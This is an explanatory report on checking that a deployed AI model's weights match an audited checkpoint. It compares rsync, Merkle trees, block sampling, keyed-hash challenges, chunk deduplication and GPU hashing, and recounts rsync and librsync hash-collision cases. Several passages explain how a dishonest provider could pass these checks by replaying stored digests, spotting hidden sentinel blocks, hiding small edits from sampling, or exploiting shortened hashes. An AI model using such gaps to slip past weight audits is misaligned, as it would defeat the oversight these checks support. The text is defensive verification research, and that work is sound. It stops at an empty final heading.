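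In principle, far less data than rsync sends would be enough. A single differing bit could be in any of 1.12 trillion places, so identifying it takes about 40 bits. For k differences among n bits, there are at least (n/k)^k possible sets of places, so identifying the right set takes at least k log₂(n/k) bits. With 20 differences, this minimum is about 90 bytes, while rsync's formula gives 16 MB.

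Haeupler (2018) explains in *Optimal Document Exchange and New Codes for Insertions and Deletions* that k log(n/k) is also enough, up to a constant factor, when the changes include insertions and deletions. Alon Orlitsky proved in 1991 that a single message of this length would let the other side reconstruct the file, but the reconstruction required an infeasible amount of computing. Haeupler's paper gives the first efficient method that reaches the limit. Efficient methods already existed for bits changed in place. According to *Efficient Document Exchange and Error Correcting Codes with Asymmetric Information* (2020), those methods rely on the check data of error-correcting codes, which are used to repair damaged transmissions.

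Haeupler's method is awkward for a verifier for two reasons. The sender must know roughly how many differences there are, or start with a guess of one and double it until the message works. The guarantee also holds only if the other file does not depend on the random choices used to make the message. That assumption is reasonable for accidental damage, but not for a provider that sees those choices before preparing its file.

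No method can help much when the changes are extensive. If 1% of the bits in the 140 GB file have changed at unpredictable places, listing those places takes about 11 GB. A verifier facing a retrained or quantised checkpoint would do better to estimate roughly how widespread the changes are.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree gives that rough picture and can also locate a single changed block. It arranges many digests so that one of them, the root, depends on every block of the file.

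To build a tree for the 140 GB file, a program cuts it into 34,179,688 blocks of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), the last of them half full, and hashes each block with SHA-256. It then joins each pair of digests into 64 bytes and hashes the result, which leaves 17,089,844 digests. It repeats this pairing and hashing until one digest, the root, remains. If a level has an odd number of digests, the last one can move up unchanged. Each round roughly halves the number of digests, so reaching the root takes 26 rounds. The full tree has about 68 million digests and takes up 2.2 GB, or 1.6% of the file's size.

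The root works like an ordinary digest, since any change to the file changes it. A Merkle tree also lets a verifier check one block without the rest of the file. For example, if a file has four blocks with digests h1, h2, h3 and h4, hashing h1 with h2 gives h12, hashing h3 with h4 gives h34, and hashing h12 with h34 gives the root.

Suppose a verifier has only the root and wants to check the third block. The provider sends the block with h4 and h12. The verifier hashes the block to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, and combines that with h12. If the result equals the root, the block is genuine, because passing this test with a different block would require finding two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest.

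For the 140 GB file, the proof contains one neighbouring 32-byte digest for each of the 26 levels, or 832 bytes in total. Including the block itself, the provider sends 4,928 bytes. Doubling the file size would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

Two parties who each have a tree can use it to locate a change:

1. They compare roots. If these are equal, they stop.
2. If the roots differ, the provider sends the two digests directly below its root.
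3. The verifier compares them with its own. If one matches, everything beneath it is unchanged.
4. The provider sends the two digests below the one that differs, and they continue down to a single block.

Finding one changed block in the 140 GB file requires sending the root and 26 pairs of digests, or 1,696 bytes. This is about 2,000 times less than the 3.7 MB rsync sends, and it locates the change to within 4 KB instead of 1.8 MB. The verifier needs the 2.2 GB tree but not the weights.

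This method takes 26 exchanges, one after another. On Tridgell's dial-up line, which had a delay of 120 milliseconds, they would take about three seconds. The provider can reduce the number of exchanges by sending several levels at a time. If it skips eight levels at each step, four exchanges and about 25 KB are enough.

If many blocks have changed, the search follows more branches and the traffic grows. After ten levels there are at most 1,024 digests to compare, totaling about 33 KB. If all of them differ, the changes are spread throughout the file, and the verifier has little reason to search further.

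People who design file-copying programs use a similar search. In *Improved Single-Round Protocols for Remote File Synchronization*, Irmak, Mihaylov and Suel describe a family of methods that compare large blocks and split the ones that don't match into smaller blocks. The earliest of these methods is older than rsync. They report that such methods often use a half to a third of rsync's bandwidth. Rsync has no good limit on its traffic in terms of the number of changes. To avoid the repeated exchanges that the search needs, Irmak and colleagues have the sender add error-correcting data to the hashes of every level, so that the receiver can recover the hashes it lacks from one message. This requires on the order of k log n log(n/k) bits, somewhat above the minimum.

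Like any comparison at fixed positions, a Merkle tree over fixed blocks fails to match identical weights when an extra note in the file header shifts them. A verifier could avoid this by hashing each tensor separately, but the two sides would have to agree to do so before building their trees.

### Checking a random sample of blocks

Calculating a digest or a Merkle root means reading the whole file. Customers of online storage companies have the same problem when they want to check whether a company still has their data. *Provable data possession at untrusted stores* (Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, 2007) proposed checking a random sample of the data instead.

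Before uploading a file, the customer uses a secret key to calculate a short tag for each block. The company stores the file and the tags, and the customer keeps the key. To run a check, the customer names some random blocks. The company combines those blocks and their tags into one short proof, and the customer uses the key to test whether the combined blocks match the combined tags. In *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, a longer account of the scheme, Ateniese and colleagues put the request and the reply at slightly more than 1,000 bits each, whatever the size of the file. In their tests, checking a 64 MB file took about 0.4 seconds when they sampled blocks and 1.8 seconds when they checked every block.

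If a fraction f of the blocks has changed, each randomly chosen block is unchanged with probability 1 − f. The chance that a sample of c blocks includes at least one changed block is therefore

P(detection) = 1 − (1 − f)^c

The formula treats the choices as independent. Choosing c different blocks, as Ateniese and colleagues do, makes detection slightly more likely. With f = 0.01 and c = 460, the formula gives 1 − 0.99^460, or just over 99%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of blocks in the file, so 460 blocks are enough for a 40 MB file or a 140 GB one. The table applies the formula to the 140 GB file, with 4 KB blocks.

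| Share of blocks changed | Blocks needed for a 99% chance of detection | Data the provider reads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 29 KB |
| 10% | 44 | 180 KB |
| 1% | 459 | 1.9 MB |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 19 MB |
| One block | 33.8 million | 139 GB |

Sampling works very well when most of the file's blocks have changed. Quantising a model or training it further usually changes most blocks, so a provider that answered from such a file would fail after a handful of samples.

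Sampling is almost useless against a small change. If one block in the 140 GB file is different, a sample of 460 blocks includes it with probability 460/34,179,688, or about 1 in 74,000. A verifier who took a new sample every day would need about 200 years, on average, to find it. Yet one or two blocks can hold a whole tensor, such as GPT-2's "h.10.ln_1.weight", which is 3,072 bytes.

Storage researchers use error-correcting data to protect files against small changes, but this does not help check which model is running. Juels and Kaliski (2007), in *PORs*, give the example of a company that corrupts three random bits of a stored file. Their check would probably miss the change, but the customer could still rebuild the original exactly from error-correcting data in the stored file. Ateniese and colleagues use the same remedy. Verifiers, however, need to know whether the provider is running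 altered weights, and they cannot learn that from being able to repair the weights later.

Juels and Kaliski's own scheme has the further difficulty that it works only if the company holding the file cannot tell check blocks from data. The customer encrypts the file and hides random check blocks, called sentinels, among the encrypted data. In each check, the customer requests the values of a few sentinels, whose positions only the customer knows. If the company has corrupted 20% of the file, each sentinel has about a one in five chance of revealing it, and a few hundred make detection practically certain. A storage company never needs to decrypt the file, but a model provider has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and could then see which blocks were sentinels.

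### Fresh challenges

A dishonest provider can repeat a known digest or Merkle root without reading the file. It can also repeat block digests if it has kept the 2.2 GB tree.

A fresh challenge prevents this. In the simplest version Juels and Kaliski describe, the verifier chooses a random key and computes a keyed hash of the file, a digest that depends on both the file and the key. The verifier keeps the key and the hash secret, then later reveals the key and asks the provider for the hash. Since the provider has not seen the key before, it has to read all 140 GB again.

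The key should come before the file's data in the hash input. SHA-256 processes its input in order, so if the key came last, a provider could process the file once, save the intermediate result, and then compute the hash for any key without the file.

In the polynomial method, the random number r already serves as a fresh challenge, because a provider cannot compute A(r) for an unexpected r unless it stores the file or an equivalent amount of information. In sampling, the random choice of blocks serves the same purpose, provided that the reply depends on the blocks' contents and not just on their stored digests.

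The verifier also has to know the right answer, and this is where the methods differ most.

| What the verifier holds | Number of fresh checks | What the provider reads | What the provider sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The audited file | Unlimited | The whole file or a sample | One digest |
| Keys and answers prepared earlier | One for each pair | The whole file | One digest |
| A Merkle root | Unlimited | A sample | The sampled blocks and their proofs |
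| The secret key from Ateniese and colleagues' scheme | Unlimited | A sample | One short proof |

For a model with public weights, the verifier can download the file and compute the answer to any challenge. For a secret model, the auditor may have access only during the audit. A Merkle root would let the auditor keep checking afterwards, but the provider would have to reveal some of its weights each time. Ateniese and colleagues' scheme avoids sending whole blocks, but the auditor would have to compute all the tags during the audit, and the provider would have to store them.

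Prepared keys and answers are the only option in the table that covers every byte of the file without requiring the verifier to keep a copy. Juels and Kaliski count it as a drawback that the verifier must store a separate value for each check. That matters to a customer with thousands of files, but little for one model. A 32-byte key and a 32-byte answer for every week of a year take up 3,328 bytes. Preparing them takes more work because the auditor has to run 52 keyed hashes over 140 GB, or about 7.3 TB of hashing in total. The auditor can still read the file just once by feeding each piece to all 52 hashes. For each check, the verifier sends one key and compares the reply with the stored answer. A match doesn't rule out that the provider serves customers from another copy.

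## Measurements on model files: what chunk matching finds and what hashing costs

Rsync's method is worth its extra traffic only if the deployed and audited checkpoints share long stretches of identical bytes. Nobody seems to have measured this overlap for audits, but people who store large collections of models have searched them for repeated data to save space. Xet, the storage system behind Hugging Face, is the main published use of a rolling hash on model weights.

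### How Xet cuts files into chunks

Rsync cuts one file into fixed blocks and slides a window along the other file to look for them. Xet uses content-defined chunking, in which the data determine where each chunk ends. Data that appear in both files therefore tend to be cut into the same chunks, even if they start at different positions.

Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* (2024) illustrates this with the text "transformerstransformerstransformers". A program hashes four letters at a time and cuts the text wherever the hash meets a fixed condition. If the hash of "mers" meets it, the text splits into three identical "transformers" chunks. Adding "super" before the last word changes the third chunk to "supertransformers", but the other two don't change because the cuts still fall after "mers".

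Denis (2025), in *XET*, a draft public specification of the system, gives the full procedure. The rolling hash, Gearhash, is a 64-bit number h that starts at zero. For each byte b of the file, the program doubles h and adds an entry from a fixed table of 256 large numbers:

h = (2h + TABLE[b]) mod 2^64

Each doubling shifts the contribution of older bytes one bit to the left, and after 64 more bytes a contribution has been shifted out of the hash. The hash therefore depends only on the last 64 bytes. Unlike rsync's rolling checksum, Gearhash doesn't have to subtract the byte that leaves this window.

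Three rules then set the boundaries:

- The program makes no cut until the chunk has reached 8 KB (8,192 bytes), unless the file ends first.
- After that, it cuts wherever the top 16 bits of h are all zero.
- If the chunk reaches 128 KB, the program cuts there regardless of h.

Sixteen given bits are all zero at about one position in 65,536, which gives the target chunk size of 64 KB. With both size limits applied, chunks of random data would average about 63,700 bytes, and around 15% would reach the maximum.

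rsync uses its rolling checksum to find possible matches, while Xet uses its rolling hash only to choose where to cut a file into chunks. Xet then identifies each chunk by a 32-byte digest from BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash function. To get the file hash, it combines the digests and sizes of the file's chunks in a kind of Merkle tree and hashes the root once more.

This arrangement lets each side cut and hash its own file without hearing from the other, so an auditor could do so once and keep the list of digests. According to Hugging Face's *Deduplication*, a 20 GB file has 312,500 chunks, so the list would be 10 MB, or 0.05% of the file. For a 140 GB file, it would be about 70 MB. To check only whether two files were equal, a verifier could compare their 32-byte file hashes. Both sides would have to use the same table, size limits and BLAKE3 keys, and neither could compare a Xet file hash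 with an ordinary SHA-256 digest.

Xet does not look for every match. According to Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification*, a program uploading a file may query the site-wide index only about the file's first chunk and roughly one in 1,024 of the others. It may also store some chunks twice to keep a file's data together. The storage Xet saves therefore underestimates how much data two models share.

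### How much related checkpoints share

Chunk matching finds little duplicate data among unrelated models. In *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility*, Su, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined 900 models downloaded from Hugging Face by October 2022, totaling 576 GB and including language, audio and image models. Duplicate layers made up 5.72% of the data. Cutting the files into smaller pieces raised the share only slightly, to 7.50% with fixed 4 KB blocks, 7.95% with fixed 512-byte blocks and 8.22% with content-defined chunks. Su and colleagues chose the sample to cover different kinds of model, so these figures indicate little about how much data an audited checkpoint shares with a modified copy of it.

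Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, studied models that are much more closely related. Their storage system, now known as ZipLLM, compares whole tensors. They tested it on 1,742 models, totalling 20.16 TB, from five families of language models: Qwen2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and two versions of Llama. Most were fine-tuned models, meaning that someone had trained an existing model further for a particular purpose. Wang and colleagues compared four sizes of piece:

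| Piece compared | Duplicate data | Distinct hashes | Speed (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 3.8% | 5,683 | 6,503 |
| Layer | 7.5% | 63,878 | 1,290 |
| Tensor | 11.1% | 452,109 | 1,350 |
| Content-defined chunk | 12.1% | 221,818,920 | 52 |

Chunk matching found one percentage point more duplicate data than tensor matching but needed about 490 times as many hashes. Wang and colleagues found that most of the duplicate chunks belonged to tensors that were repeated across models. In one model they examined closely, the main exception was the embedding tensor, which holds a row of numbers for each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary. When developers add words, this tensor gets longer and its hash no longer matches, but chunk matching can still recognise many of the old rows.

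Even in this sample, nearly 88% of the data had no exact duplicate. Fine-tuning usually changes some numbers in most of the large tensors, so rsync would report most fine-tuned models as different from their originals almost everywhere.

*TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 2,890 models. Matching whole tensors removed 23% of the tensors but only 10.6% of the data (from 44.86 TB to 40.11 TB), so the duplicates were mostly small tensors. Many of the same researchers worked on both studies and built the new sample from the earlier one, so this result is not independent confirmation.

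Both papers report much larger savings, 49.5% for ZipLLM and 70.5% for TensorDex. Most of ZipLLM's saving and all of TensorDex's comes from compression, mainly delta compression, which stores a tensor as its differences from a similar one. The program needs both tensors in the same place to calculate those differences, so these figures do not show how much rsync could match between distant machines.

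Chunk matching found more duplication in some individual cases. When Hugging Face ran its chunking estimate on two versions of GPT-2's weight file, about 75% of the second version needed no new storage. Hugging Face also reported 30–85% duplication for some fine-tuned models and training checkpoints, but it described this as early research and did not specify the sample.

In Hugging Face's *From Chunks to Blocks* (2025), Xet reduced 29 quantised versions of Google's Gemma 2 9B from 191 GB to about 97 GB. Wang and colleagues got 93 GB for the same files with either chunk or tensor matching. Matching whole tensors saved as much space as matching chunks, so the versions probably share complete tensors stored at the same precision. This overlap does not mean that the quantised versions share bytes with the original, unquantised model.

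Wang and colleagues found 1.18 million exact duplicates among 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face, many of them unmodified models that users had uploaded again. An ordinary digest is enough to recognise exact copies.

### Harmless changes that break byte equality

Developers and serving software often rewrite a checkpoint without intending to change the model. The table shows whether each method would still recognise the weights after such a rewrite. Rsync and content-defined chunking share a column because both look for identical runs of bytes.

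| Change | Rsync-style or chunk matching | A hash of each tensor |
|---|---|---|
| A note added to the header | Yes | Yes |
| Tensors reordered or moved between files | Yes, if the search covers all the files | Yes |
| A new file format with the same numbers | Mostly | Yes, except for tensors that the conversion trims or pads |
| Matrices split across devices | Only where long runs of bytes survive | No, unless the verifier splits the audited tensors in the same way |
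| An adapter merged into the weights | Only in tensors the adapter leaves alone | Only in tensors the adapter leaves alone |
| Quantisation | No | No |

Before Xet, a user who changed one line of descriptive text in a GGUF file (a common format for quantised models) had to upload the entire multi-gigabyte file again. A verifier who hashes each tensor separately and matches the hashes by tensor name can ignore both the header and the tensor order. This is useful because many safetensors files list their tensors alphabetically instead of in the original model's order, as Wang and colleagues note.

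According to vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync*, converting weights from Megatron, a program for training large models, to Hugging Face's format does not always preserve every byte. For example, the conversion may trim unused rows that Megatron added to the embedding tensor. This changes the tensor's hash, but rsync could still match the remaining rows.

Chunk matching is harder when a model is split across several graphics processors (GPUs). vLLM (2026), widely used software for running language models, cuts, transposes and reshapes tensors as it loads them. For example, a matrix with 4,096 columns of two-byte numbers, stored row by row, takes up 8,192 bytes per row. If eight GPUs each take a group of complete rows, long runs of bytes stay intact. If they each take a group of columns instead, each GPU receives only 1,024 bytes from each row, which is too few for one of Xet's chunks. Transposing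 the matrix also separates numbers that were next to each other in the file.

vLLM's developers needed to reproduce these rearrangements in order to send new weights directly to each GPU. They give the loading program an empty "recording tensor", which has the right shape but no data, and log every operation that the program performs on it. The training machine then applies the same operations to the real weights. The developers did not design this for auditing, but a verifier with the audited checkpoint could use such a log to calculate what each GPU should hold, and then hash that.

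Adapters are small sets of extra weights that customise a model without altering its original ones. In the common LoRA method, an adapter has two small matrices, A and B, for each large matrix W it modifies. The server can keep the adapter separate or merge it in by calculating W + BA. Both options give the same model apart from rounding, but merging can change every number in W. In Wang and colleagues' sample, 388 of the 1,742 models were adapters, and together they took up only 20 GB, so hashing an adapter separately from the original model adds little computation. If the provider has merged them, the verifier would have to repeat the merge with the same precision and rounding before comparing hashes.

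To check a quantised deployment, a verifier could quantise the audited checkpoint with the same program and settings and hash the result, if the program always gives the same output. Wang and colleagues suggest a similar method for storage, where a site would keep the original model and produce quantised versions on request. Auditing the quantised file itself is simpler, and also safer because quantisation can change a model's answers, in which case a failed match is a useful warning.

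Converting numbers from BF16 to the longer F32 format is a milder case. It adds 16 zero bits to each number, which breaks up every run of matching bytes but loses no information. The verifier can remove the zeros and then compare hashes.

### When 99% of the weights stay the same

Recent work on reinforcement learning gives an example of the small, scattered changes that rsync handles badly. In this training, a model attempts tasks and the training program adjusts the model's weights based on the results. Separate machines often generate the attempts, and they need the new weights after each adjustment, called a step.

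Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) reports that about 99% of BF16 weights are identical from one training step to the next, and never less than 98%. Sending only the changed weights of a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, reduced each update from 1.2 GB to 20–35 MB. *Delta Weight Sync*, from the documentation for the training program verl, states that over 99% of the bytes usually stay the same. Baseten, a company that hosts models, found that about 0.09% of the numbers differed in its test data for a much larger model, GLM-5.3. These developers were describing their own systems, but all report that little changes from step to step.

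The BF16 format explains much of this. It keeps only eight significant binary digits, so neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, and rounding usually erases an adjustment of 0.000001. The training program normally keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which such adjustments add up over many steps.

If 1% of BF16 weights change at random positions, rsync would find almost none of this similarity. A 700-byte block holds 350 weights and has only a 3% chance of staying the same, while a 64 KB chunk holds 32,768 weights and has practically no chance. At Baseten's rate of 0.09%, the 700-byte block would stay the same 73% of the time, but the 64 KB chunk would still almost never match. Clustered changes would leave more blocks intact.

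The update systems avoid this problem because the sender has both versions of the weights. One common method, XOR, compares the versions bit by bit and writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ. The long runs of zeros compress well. Baseten reduced 716.56 GiB of XOR data for GLM-5.3 to 1.55 GiB, or about 0.2%. The receiver combines the decompressed data with its old copy to recover the new weights exactly, so both sides must start from the same version. NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* requires an identical starting checkpoint on both groups of machines and does not support quantised weights. The method in vLLM's *Delta Weight Sync* supports quantised weights because it compares raw bytes without interpreting them as numbers.

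An honest provider could use the same method when it updates a model after an audit. It would send the verifier the differences, and the verifier would apply them to the audited checkpoint and hash the result. If the hash matched the digest of the deployed file, the verifier would know which weights had changed. This would require the provider to disclose the changes and the verifier to have a full copy of the audited checkpoint. Changing only a few weights could still change the model's behaviour a lot, since a training step is meant to change what the model does.

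### Estimating how different two models are

When no blocks match, a verifier may still want to know whether the deployed model is a slightly adjusted copy of the audited one or an unrelated model. Wang and colleagues measure this with the "bit distance", the average number of bits that differ between corresponding weights. In a simulation with 16-bit BF16 weights, fine-tuned models differed from their originals by 3.5 to 6 bits per weight, while models from different families differed by more than 6.

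For real models, Wang and colleagues chose a threshold of 4 bits, which correctly identified whether two models belonged to the same family 93.5% of the time. This threshold is near the bottom of the simulated range, so real fine-tuned models may be closer to their originals than the simulation suggests. The threshold also cannot reliably separate successive releases such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, which differ by only about 4 bits per weight.

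Calculating the bit distance requires both sets of weights. Lan and colleagues can estimate it from a much smaller summary, called a TensorSketch, which takes up 8 KB per tensor:

1. The program sets up two rows of 1,024 counters, all starting at zero.
2. For every bit in the tensor that equals 1, a hash of the bit's position selects one counter in each row and determines whether to add or subtract one.
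3. To compare two tensors of the same shape, the program subtracts their counters, squares the results and adds them up in each row. The average of the two rows is the estimated number of differing bits.

Bits that match in both tensors cancel. If three bits differ and affect three different counters, the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If two differing bits affect the same counter, they contribute 4 or 0, depending on their signs, which averages to the correct value of 2. With 1,024 counters per row, the estimate should usually be within a few percent.

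The models in the TensorDex sample averaged about 333 tensors and 15.5 GB each, so the sketches for one model would take about 2.7 MB, small enough to send to a verifier. Unlike rsync, this method can distinguish a model with 1% of its weights changed from one with all of them changed. It suits honest providers best, because Lan and colleagues designed it to find tensors that compress well together, not to resist deception. TensorDex also identifies exact duplicates with the non-cryptographic xxHash, which an auditor would want to replace with SHA-256 or BLAKE3.

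### The cost of reading and hashing every byte

A digest takes longer to calculate than to send. At the speeds Wang and colleagues measured on a 48-core server, hashing the tensors of a 140 GB checkpoint would take about 1 minute 44 seconds. Content-defined chunking would take about 45 minutes, because the program they tested can hash separate tensors in parallel but must scan each file sequentially to find the chunk boundaries.

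Their fastest result, 6,503 MB per second for whole files, would cut the time to 22 seconds. That speed probably depends on hashing many files at once, since SHA-256 cannot process different parts of one file in parallel. Large checkpoints would benefit too, because they usually consist of dozens of files. Disk speed may then become the limit. One of Lan and colleagues' test volumes could supply at most 2,000 MiB per second, so reading 140 GB from it would take 67 seconds.

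Hashing on the GPU can be much faster if the weights are already in its memory. Gan and Ghodsi (*Sentry*, 2025) tested this with five models, ranging from ResNet152 (60 million weights) to GPT2-XL (1.6 billion). They compared an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU with 48 GB of memory, with a 64-core AMD processor. Sentry divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of blocks at once and combines their digests in a Merkle tree.

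The fastest GPU version, which hashes the tensors where they lie in memory, was between 11 and 269 times as fast as hashing on the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi report that the CPU took up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. If the slowest function was SHA-3, which had the 269-fold speedup, the GPU took about a tenth of a second. The speedup was smaller for SHA-256 because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. An NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU, hashed GPT2-XL with SHA-256 52 times as fast as the CPU did.

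These comparisons somewhat overstate the GPU's advantage. The standard software on the processor hashed the data in sequence, while Sentry used a tree to hash it in parallel, which a 64-core processor could also do. In TensorDex, an ordinary server running 192 threads identified, summarised and compressed tensors at 22.9 GB per second, although it used xxHash, which is faster. Sentry's largest test model was small by current standards. A checkpoint of several hundred gigabytes would have to be spread over many GPUs, each hashing its own part.

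Sentry's memory use depends on whether it copies tensors scattered around the GPU together before hashing them or hashes them in place. For GPT2-XL, copying required another 8.6 GB, as much as the model itself, whereas hashing in place required 54 MB. Sentry can also produce a separate digest for each layer, which is usually slower but would let a verifier see which layers had changed. For ResNet152, which has 932 layers, using separate digests increased the signed record from 558 bytes to about 295 KB.

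Gan and Ghodsi also tested lattice hashing, which replaces the tree with addition. Sentry hashes each block together with its position, divides the digest into 16-bit numbers and adds these to a running total, discarding any overflow. The order of addition does not matter, so the GPU can add each result as soon as it is ready. Hashing in place on the GPU was up to 500 times as fast as using the same method on the CPU. If one block changes, the program can subtract its old digest and add the new one without rehashing the others. This would help when a developer retrains only a few layers, but not with the reinforcement-learning updates, because with 1% of the weights changing, almost every 8,192-byte block would contain a change.

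Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, describe a similar system for much larger models. Their framework, developed at Intel Labs, calculates SHA-256 and SHA-384 hashes on Intel's Xe GPUs. They state that checking a 100 GB model takes several minutes on a CPU and seconds on a GPU. The CPU figure may be too high, because they estimate elsewhere that a CPU would need 50 to 100 hours to check 10,000 models of 50 GB each, or 36 to 72 seconds per 100 GB.

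Spoczynski and Melara's goal of less than a millisecond per gigabyte on a GPU is realistic only if the GPU has already loaded the weights. They give a speed of 32 GB per second for the connection between main memory and the GPU, so moving 100 GB would take about three seconds. A high-end GPU can read its own memory at up to 3 TB per second, so it could read the same amount in about 0.03 seconds.

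Hashing loaded weights also leaves less opportunity for them to change between the check and their use. The auditor would have to calculate the expected digest in the same way, with the same block size and arrangement of tensors. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of NVIDIA GPU, so it should not matter which of those types is used. But Sentry relies on whoever runs the check being honest, and a verifier cannot assume this when the provider runs it. Spoczynski and Melara plan to address this with Intel's TDX Connect, which would extend an enclave's protection to the GPU and allow hardware attestation of the result.

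## Reported cases in which block comparison missed a change

Nobody has published two different files with the same full SHA-256 digest, so comparing these digests for whole files will reveal even the smallest edit. The failures users and researchers have reported came from shortened or weak hashes, or from programs that never read the changed data. Even with strong hashes, a verifier can wrongly conclude that two models are equivalent because almost all their blocks match.

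### Large files that rsync sent twice

In *Problem with checksum failing on large files*, an October 2002 post to rsync's mailing list, Reed (2002) reported that rsync kept copying files from 900 MB to 2.7 GB twice, while files of a few megabytes copied correctly the first time. After the first attempt at a large file, the whole-file checksums on the two machines differed. Rsync then repeated the exchange, and the second attempt succeeded.

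Barratt (2002), replying under the same title, suspected that the block checksums were too short. On its first attempt, rsync compared only 48 bits per block: the 32-bit rolling checksum and the first two bytes of the MD4 hash. Tridgell had calculated that two bytes of the strong hash were enough for files up to 64 MB, but Reed's files were at least 14 times larger. On its second attempt, rsync compared 160 bits per block, using the rolling checksum and the whole MD4 hash.

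Barratt then worked out how often 48 bits would fail for two files with nothing in common. Suppose that the receiver's list covers c blocks. If checksums behave like random numbers, any stretch of the sender's file has a chance of c/2^48 of matching one of them by accident. The sender tests a stretch at nearly every byte of its file. With s such tests,

P(no false match) = (1 − c/2^48)^s

The table gives Barratt's results for 700-byte blocks, which Baarda (2002) quoted in the same discussion. The expected number of false matches is s × c/2^48.

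| Size of each file | Blocks | Expected false matches | Chance of no false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | 149,797 | 0.06 | 0.945 |
| 500 MB | 748,983 | 1.4 | 0.248 |
| 1,000 MB | 1,497,966 | 5.6 | 0.003 |

A file ten times as large produces a hundred times as many false matches, because it has ten times as many blocks to match and ten times as many places to test. Two unrelated 17 GB files, each the size of one part of a large current checkpoint, would produce about 1,470 false matches.

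False matches are much less likely when the files are nearly identical, because the sender skips to the end of a block whenever it finds a match. For two identical files of 1,000 MB, it makes about 1.5 million tests instead of a billion, and the chance of any false match falls from over 99% to 0.8%. Baarda's version of the formula therefore counts only the bytes that differ. Changing one byte in such a file adds about 700 tests, with a roughly 1 in 270,000 chance of a false match among them, so even 48-bit checksums would rarely hide a small accidental edit.

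The whole-file checksum caught these false matches, so they led to repeated transfers rather than undetected damage to the copies. A verifier who looked only at the list of matching blocks would not have this protection.

Reed's tests supported Barratt's diagnosis. Raising the block size to 4,096 bytes did not help with files of 2.35 GB and 2.71 GB, and Barratt calculated that the smaller file would still usually fail. Reed then built a version of rsync that used four bytes of MD4 instead of two, and it copied a 2.7 GB file correctly on the first attempt. Barratt estimated that the two extra bytes would cut the failure rate for unrelated files of 2.3 GB from more than 99% to 0.04%.

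The formula probably doesn't explain everything Reed saw. In the one transfer whose log Reed posted, the receiver already had 432 MB of a 915 MB file. Rsync seems to have used 16,384-byte blocks, since the amount of data it matched on the first attempt is an exact multiple of that size. With so few blocks, the formula predicts a false match in only about one transfer in 23. Barratt had warned that real block checksums are less random than the calculation assumes, which would make false matches more common.

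Baarda concluded that the checksums had to get longer as files got larger. Larger blocks would also work, but keeping the failure rate below 5% for a 4 GB file would require blocks of 1.2 MB, which would make rsync much worse at finding small changes. According to the announcement of rsync 2.6.0, released in January 2004, the program chose the checksum length for each file with a method Baarda had supplied.

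The same release fixed a separate bug that produced wrong MD4 hashes for files of about 512 MB or more. Both machines had the same bug, so their hashes still matched and copying worked. But an auditor comparing rsync's MD4 hash of a large checkpoint with one from another program would have found that the hashes differed even when the files were identical.

### A shortened hash with no second check

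Librsync, a library written by developers other than rsync's, uses rsync's method to record the differences between two files. Backup programs such as duplicity rely on it. Samuel disclosed in *rsync and librsync collisions* (August 2014) that carefully chosen data could make librsync corrupt a file without detecting the error.

Librsync identified blocks by their MD4 hashes, although researchers had known for years how to produce different inputs with the same MD4 hash. Its rdiff tool and duplicity kept only 8 of each hash's 16 bytes. If two different blocks had the same shortened hash, librsync treated them as one block and put a copy of the first wherever the second belonged. It had no whole-file checksum to detect the error.

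Shortening a hash weakens it more than one might expect, for a reason Barratt had explained in 2002 using birthdays. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, so the chance that two people share a birthday is above 50%. Similarly, although an 8-byte hash has 2^64 possible values, a few billion random hashes are likely to include a matching pair, and an ordinary computer can calculate that many. Samuel therefore warned that replacing MD4 with a better function would not be enough if librsync still kept only 8 bytes. With 32 bytes, finding a matching pair would take around 2^128 hashes, which is far too many to compute.

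The flaw is listed as CVE-2014-8242 in the public catalogue of security flaws. *CVE-2014-8242 librsync*, the bug report that McAllister (2014) opened at the software company Red Hat, includes the developers' warning that someone who controlled one part of a file, such as a message in a mailbox or a record in a database, might use it to control other parts. Version 1.0.0 of librsync switched to a 256-bit hash from BLAKE2, a modern cryptographic hash function. Users can still choose MD4 to work with older files, but the developers advise against this if either file contains untrusted data. A provider controls every byte of its checkpoint, so the whole file is untrusted data for a verifier.

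Debian's *CVE-2014-8242* describes the flaw as a minor issue. The Debian project, which publishes a version of Linux, left it unfixed in five older releases because the fix was too disruptive. That was a reasonable choice for backups of one's own files.

Samuel reported a related but milder problem in rsync, which could cause failed transfers or limited corruption. The catalogue number does not cover rsync, which still had its whole-file checksum to catch a false match between blocks. Rsync's developers also strengthened the block checksums in version 3.1.2, released in December 2015, by changing the order in which the seed enters the calculation. According to the release notes, the change was meant to stop anyone from creating blocks that "match in sum but not content".

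### Data that the check never reads

Hash comparison cannot detect changes in data that the program skips. Fischer (2002), in *Failure to update differing file*, tried to repair a corrupted file of about 2 MB by copying a good version over it with rsync. Rsync skipped the file because its quick check compares only size and modification time. It repaired the file when Fischer either used the --checksum option or gave the corrupted file a new modification time.

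Some tools produce a "hash" of a model that leaves out the weights. DiffSynth-Studio's *diffsynth.core.loader*, part of the documentation for a program that runs image-generation models, describes a "model hash" that depends only on the names and shapes of the tensors. The program uses it to recognise which type of model a file contains, and it works well for that purpose. However, a retrained copy of a model has the same hash as the original if its tensor names and shapes are unchanged. An audit report that gives a hash should therefore also state exactly which bytes the hash covers.

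### Bad luck or an adversary

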